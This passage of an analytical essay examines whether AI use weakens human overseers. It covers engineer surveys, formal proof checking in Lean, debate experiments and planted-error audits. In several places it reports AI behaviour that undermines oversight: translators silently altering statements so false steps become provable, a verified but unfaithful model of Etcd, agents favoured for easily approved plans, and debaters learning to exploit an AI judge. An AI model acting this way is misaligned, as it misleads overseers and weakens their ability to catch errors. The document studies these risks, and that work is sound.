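| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

Programmers who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well as those without AI. This matches the results for people who asked for hints in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment. Those who left the debugging to the assistant scored lowest and took the longest, although they may have needed so much help because they found the tasks hard. The groups are tiny and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the table is only a guide to which habits are worth testing, not evidence that they work.

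The participants had never used the library before, so the experiment tested never-skilling rather than the loss of an existing skill. They took the quiz right after the tasks, so it doesn't show what they would have remembered a month later.

Never-skilling is also a problem for experienced workers. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". Programmers have to learn new libraries throughout their careers, just as tax officials have to learn new rules. An overseer who kept every skill she had in 2022 but learned nothing properly afterwards would gradually get worse at her job.

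### What Anthropic's engineers said

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work. More of them used Claude daily for debugging (55%) than for any other task.

Some engineers worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". They needed their coding skills to check Claude's work, but using Claude meant they practised those skills less. One said, "I worry much more about the oversight and supervision problem" than about being able to do the work alone. Another pointed out that a person who tracks down a hard bug learns how the system works by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so its user learns less about the system.

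A senior engineer mostly used Claude for tasks where they already knew what a good answer should look like, which they had learned by programming "the hard way". Similarly, Bainbridge's operators could supervise automatic plants because they had once run them manually. The engineer thought someone earlier in their career would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning.

Others were less worried. One was sure their skills were fading but thought they could get them back, and added, "I just don't need them anymore!" Another said exploring ideas faster with AI had helped them learn.

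These engineers know the work well, but their comments are opinions about their own skills. The survey wasn't anonymous, their employer makes Claude, and people with strong views about it may have been more likely to reply. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so they were still doing a good deal of checking at the time.

Their work was already becoming less like conversation and more like a plant operator's job, with fewer messages to send and longer stretches of work to review. Anthropic also analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. Between February and August 2025, the average number of actions the agent took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to 21, while the number of user messages fell by a third.

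Anthropic's detailed records of what its engineers did with AI couldn't show whether those engineers could still find a bug without it. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that this gap is general, because usage data show people applying the expertise they already have, while experiments measure learning but only in narrow groups. According to Fan, existing measurements can't establish whether AI is eroding skills across the population. AI researchers have also paid this question little attention. *Brainrot* searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none about deskilling.

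### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go much further than Fan, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They write mainly about AI agents, whose users approve plans and actions as well as read answers.

They argue that an agent tires its users by repeatedly asking for permission and producing more text than anyone can follow, so users start approving things without looking properly. They also argue that, over a longer period, people who use AI become worse at judging the agent's work because they have fewer occasions to look for evidence, doubt what they read and build up their own knowledge. Beginners may never become good at it.

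Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the AI, because developers use people's approvals and ratings to evaluate and train AI systems. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write smooth plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. They present this loop as a possibility and don't show it happening with agents. It is plausible, though, because research they cite found that people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily.

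Their slogan is too broad, because much of their evidence is about people who let AI do work they used to do themselves, rather than people who oversee AI. Someone who spends her days looking for faults in AI-written code is practising the skill she needs, as long as she later finds out which faults she missed. The slogan fits better where faults are rare and nobody tells overseers what they missed, as in the automatic plants Bainbridge described.

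One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are exaggerated and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it is still working. This is a good reply for agents but a weak one for chatbots, which, like search engines, return something for the user to judge.

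They also cite people's reports of their own decline and the brain recordings by Kosmyna and colleagues. Neither is strong evidence of lasting harm, and the Norwegian trial now gives the objection some support. Their claim that AI is changing faster than people can adapt is better supported. But that would make oversight harder even for people whose skills were intact, so it doesn't show that oversight damages skills.

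Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem by giving overseers clearer explanations and fuller records. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and propose several such tools. But they point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people too trusting. The experiments by Si and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues support this, although Warren and colleagues found no such harm when the evidence was one click away. Mitchell and colleagues also say that AI use weakens the abilities people need to judge an explanation, but this assumes what they are trying to prove. Their best point, about organisations, is that a clearer screen won't help much if a reviewer is exhausted or doesn't know the subject.

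The remaining objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to watch them closely. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has demonstrated this, and that systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will inevitably fail sometimes. This is their most convincing reply, because people would need some form of oversight to find out whether alignment had worked. Their point that regulations already require oversight is less persuasive, because a legal duty doesn't prove that oversight is needed.

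They add that training AI on people's preferences won't reliably fix the problem, because people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less careful. They see developers' move towards training AI on feedback from other AI systems as another reason to doubt that human feedback will keep AI on course. But this shift also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because careless human approvals do less damage to training if developers rely on them less.

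## Whether tools, training or institutions can make up for weaker skills

Premise 5 is that nothing else makes up for the loss of reasoning, source-checking and reading skills. It would be false if people whose skills had weakened could still catch an AI system's faults with the help of better tools, better-designed chatbots or other people. However, some of the most promising kinds of help depend on the skills they are supposed to replace.

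### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program at its core, the kernel, rejects any step that doesn't follow.

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. Reading the resulting 43.1 million lines at one line a second would take about six working years, but nobody has to read them all because Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, has checked every line. The work also found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. One was in the argument for the Unbalanced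 Group Theorem, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they used a different argument to avoid it.

Someone still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. If a mistake in the definition of "simple group" had meant that no group could qualify, the theorem would have been true and the kernel would have accepted it, but mathematicians would have learned nothing from it.

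*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small such a slip can be, using a theorem about functions reaching a highest value. The same mistakes are easier to see with people in a room. "Somebody here is at least as tall as everyone here" is false if the room is empty, so the author has to add that somebody is in it. "For everyone here, there is somebody here at least as tall" is true of any room, because each person is as tall as himself, so it is useless as a claim about who is tallest. Lean accepts all three versions as properly written statements, but only the one that mentions a non-empty room is both true and what the author meant.

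AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean make mistakes like these, and they make them most where a checker is most needed. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and made a copy of each with an error in it. In one copy, 3ˣ = 5 led to 3ˣ⁺² = 51 instead of 45. Kimina, a specialised translator, made *x* a whole number without flagging the change. No whole-number power of 3 is 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. All four specialised translators often made errors of this kind, and the one that handled correct steps best generally made them most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, made them much less often.

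*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system for checking students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small slip, and the system fixed it because Lean wouldn't otherwise accept the statement.

Formal verification is more practical for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines and show that the programs won't crash from memory errors on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The project automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications, so nobody had to write a new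 one for each library. That works because "doesn't crash" means much the same for every program. A tax authority would also want to know that its software calculates tax correctly, and somebody would have to write the rules for that calculation into a specification.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that a checked proof leaves open whether the formal model matches the real program and whether the specification describes what people want. In their example, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude produced more or less the textbook version of the method Etcd is based on, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd itself. Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress how much expertise verification takes, but the translation experiments support them.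 The software underneath a proof can also fail. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer ran a verified program on a large number of test inputs and found a memory error in the Lean software it ran on.

Proof checkers greatly reduce how much people have to read, but the little that remains must be read very carefully. Whoever reads the statement being proved needs the skill that David Olson thought literacy taught, of separating what the words say from what somebody must have meant. Fewer people need this skill when a proof checker is used, but it is essential for those who do. Most of what overseers read can't be put into Lean at all, so a proof checker can't tell them, for example, whether a consultants' report has been fair to the old scheme.

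### Two AIs arguing before a judge

Researchers have tried using AI to help people judge ordinary prose. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that a false story is harder to keep up than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks with a single AI that argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy is fairly similar to questioning a mistaken chatbot.

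In the best-known early experiments, by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, judges answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read, and they did better with debate than with consultancy. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that this advantage shrank when judges could see the passage, which suggests that the debaters had helped partly by quoting it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a more worrying result from 2024, in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

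More recent experiments use questions about the world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims, such as that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, before and after a three-round exchange with GPT-4o in which they could ask questions. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while with a consultant it went from 61% to 60%.

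That flat average hides two large effects. The table uses Rahman and colleagues' detailed figures to split the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant was defending the truth.

| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| A consultant arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

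People could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. When a consultant disagreed with them and was right, they came round in about 75% of sessions, but a wrong consultant still talked them out of a correct answer in about 51%.

As with Shaw and Nave's chatbot, a single adviser can still be the better choice on average. If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, they would do better with it than with debate once it was right about 70% of the time. But when the adviser was wrong, people did worse than chance.

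In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics few people know about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person judged only one question. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

A score of 58% is only a little better than guessing, because there were two possible answers. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, which are small enough that the gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

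After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people a different question on the same topic, to see whether they could apply what they had learned. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%. The researchers say that the benefit transfers, but their own statistical test provides no evidence that the rise was more than chance.

Both experiments probably make consultants look somewhat weak, because a model has to defend an answer it would not have given by itself. But a company that trained its AI to win debates might teach it which arguments people fall for. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters trained with an AI judge learned to exploit that judge.

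An organisation could also let an AI do the judging. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Even 79% is well above the human scores, although the researchers had arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief. But an AI judge may share the debaters' blind spots because it learned from much of the same text, and one reason to have a human overseer is to catch mistakes that AI systems have in common.

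Debate is still the best evidence against premise 5 for judging prose, because it helped people who knew very little about the subject. It helps by giving them two conflicting accounts to compare, which also gives them some of the practice they lose when they read a single confident answer. But no experiment has compared strong and weak readers as judges, and a person who can't follow one long argument may not do any better with two.

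### Conversations that make people think first

Few people would hold a debate to check a chatbot's answer to an everyday question, such as one about a lease. A more realistic hope for such questions is that designers can change the conversation so that users keep thinking.

Tutoring has the most encouraging results. In experiments by Bastani and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, people who got hints instead of answers did about as well as people without AI. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which students who used an AI tutor designed around research on teaching learned more than twice as much as students in an active class, and in less time. This was a demanding comparison, because active classes, where students work on problems instead of just listening, usually produce more learning than lectures. The result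 is also unusually good, since the average gain across the experiments Contractor and Reyes compared was small.

Someone who learns a subject well from an AI tutor will be better at spotting errors in that subject. But a tutor that is nearly always right gives students little practice at doubting it, so an overseer would need some lessons in which the tutor is wrong.

At work, people mostly want an answer rather than a lesson. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that they record their own view before they see the AI's. The official with the consultants' report might write "savings look too high, nothing on the cost of the old scheme" before asking the chatbot. He is then less likely to be swayed by its first sentence, and he still has a record of his original view if he changes his mind.

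Those notes could be more useful than Mitchell and colleagues suggest, because they would give an organisation a record of its staff's unaided judgment, which most organisations now lack. Comparing a few years of first judgments with what turned out to be true would show whether that judgment was getting worse.

There is less evidence that such designs build skill. Judging the evidence first didn't detectably help the participants in Trattner's own study. He mentions an experiment on recommending exercises, in which the AI explained its choice by contrasting it with an alternative. People then did better on their own, but the researchers tested them straight away. It is unclear whether compulsory checks like Liao and Sundar's would make people more discerning.

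Even an effective design would help only if people were willing to use it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Favero and colleagues describe a study in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less, because they mistook effort for a sign of failure. Many pupils in Kreijkes and colleagues' experiment similarly misjudged the chatbot.

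In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) read 49 essays by students at three Swiss schools on whether AI changes what it means to learn. Just over half of the students asked for AI that supports thinking, for example by asking questions or holding back the solution. But they were writing for teachers, who presumably like to hear this, and they may not choose such a tool when they have homework due.

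A company that sells a chatbot to the public has little reason to make it withhold answers, since users can switch to one that doesn't. A school or government department has more power because it can choose the tool and make its use compulsory, but an impatient pupil can still use another chatbot on her phone.

### Leaving it to specialists

Societies already manage with very few people who can inspect a bridge or audit a bank, so perhaps they could also manage with few who can check AI.

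Overseeing the most advanced systems could require very few skilled reviewers. Suppose ten companies each publish four risk reports a year, and each report takes three reviewers two months. That is full-time work for 20 people, or 40 if a second team checks everything independently. If reviewers' careers lasted ten years and only one trainee in ten was good enough, maintaining that number would take 40 new trainees a year. A university department could teach that many, even in a country where hardly anyone else read anything longer than a page.

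The number of reviewers needed grows quickly when AI does ordinary professional work, because a good reviewer of safety reports can't judge a drug trial or a drainage plan. If each of several hundred specialisms needs a few dozen reviewers, a country would need something like ten thousand in total, which is still a small share of the workforce.

Specialists also can't check what they never see. They can review a company's risk report or a department's published study, but no specialist will be checking when a chatbot explains a tenant's lease to her. Experts could test the chatbot on a thousand sample leases and publish its error rate. That would help her decide how far to trust the chatbot in general, but she still wouldn't know whether it had misread a clause in her own lease.

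Training is a harder problem than numbers. When an Anthropic researcher used Claude to produce a 13-million-line computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the company showed it to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who confirmed that it rested on "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". Axiom likewise consulted group theorists whose work the classification rests on. These mathematicians can judge such proofs because they spent decades doing mathematics without AI. It isn't clear where their successors will come from if AI writes the proofs. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators in 1983.

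An employer could recreate some of that experience. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, and that nobody approve work they stand to gain from. They also propose planting known errors in an AI's output to see whether the overseer catches them. They argue that several of these measures keep working even when the overseer's judgment has begun to fail, because the measures don't depend on it. For example, a tired reviewer's score on planted errors will show that she is missing things even if she doesn't notice.

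That is a good answer to premise 5 in principle. In the earlier signal detection example, an overseer who lost skill went from catching 84% of faults to catching half. If her manager planted 20 faults, the number she found would fall from about 17 to about 10, which would be hard to overlook. With only five planted faults, it would fall from about four to two or three, which could be bad luck. The manager would also have to count how often she flagged sound work, to tell whether she had lost skill or just become less suspicious.

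Mitchell and colleagues collected these remedies from research on automation and added a few of their own, but didn't test any of them. They admit that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on whatever the employer measures. Unassisted practice one day a fortnight also takes a tenth of a person's working time, and it is easy to cut when the AI seems to be doing well. Airlines make time for it because regulators require it and crashes are hard to hide.

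Bad oversight of AI is easier to hide than bad bridge inspection, which may eventually lead to a collapse. If the reviewers of AI systems slowly got worse, their reports would look much the same as before, and the public couldn't tell a year with few problems from one in which the reviewers had missed everything. Deloitte's invented citations became public because an outsider noticed them.

Rival teams of reviewers would help, since each would have a reason to point out what the other missed. But the public would then have to judge between two well-informed sides, like the judges in the debate experiments, who were right between 58% and 70% of the time. If an independent body planted errors and published the scores for finding them, outsiders would understand those scores much more easily than the reviewers' arguments. However, that body would have to keep inventing new kinds of error, which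 would require people who can still find errors without being told where to look.
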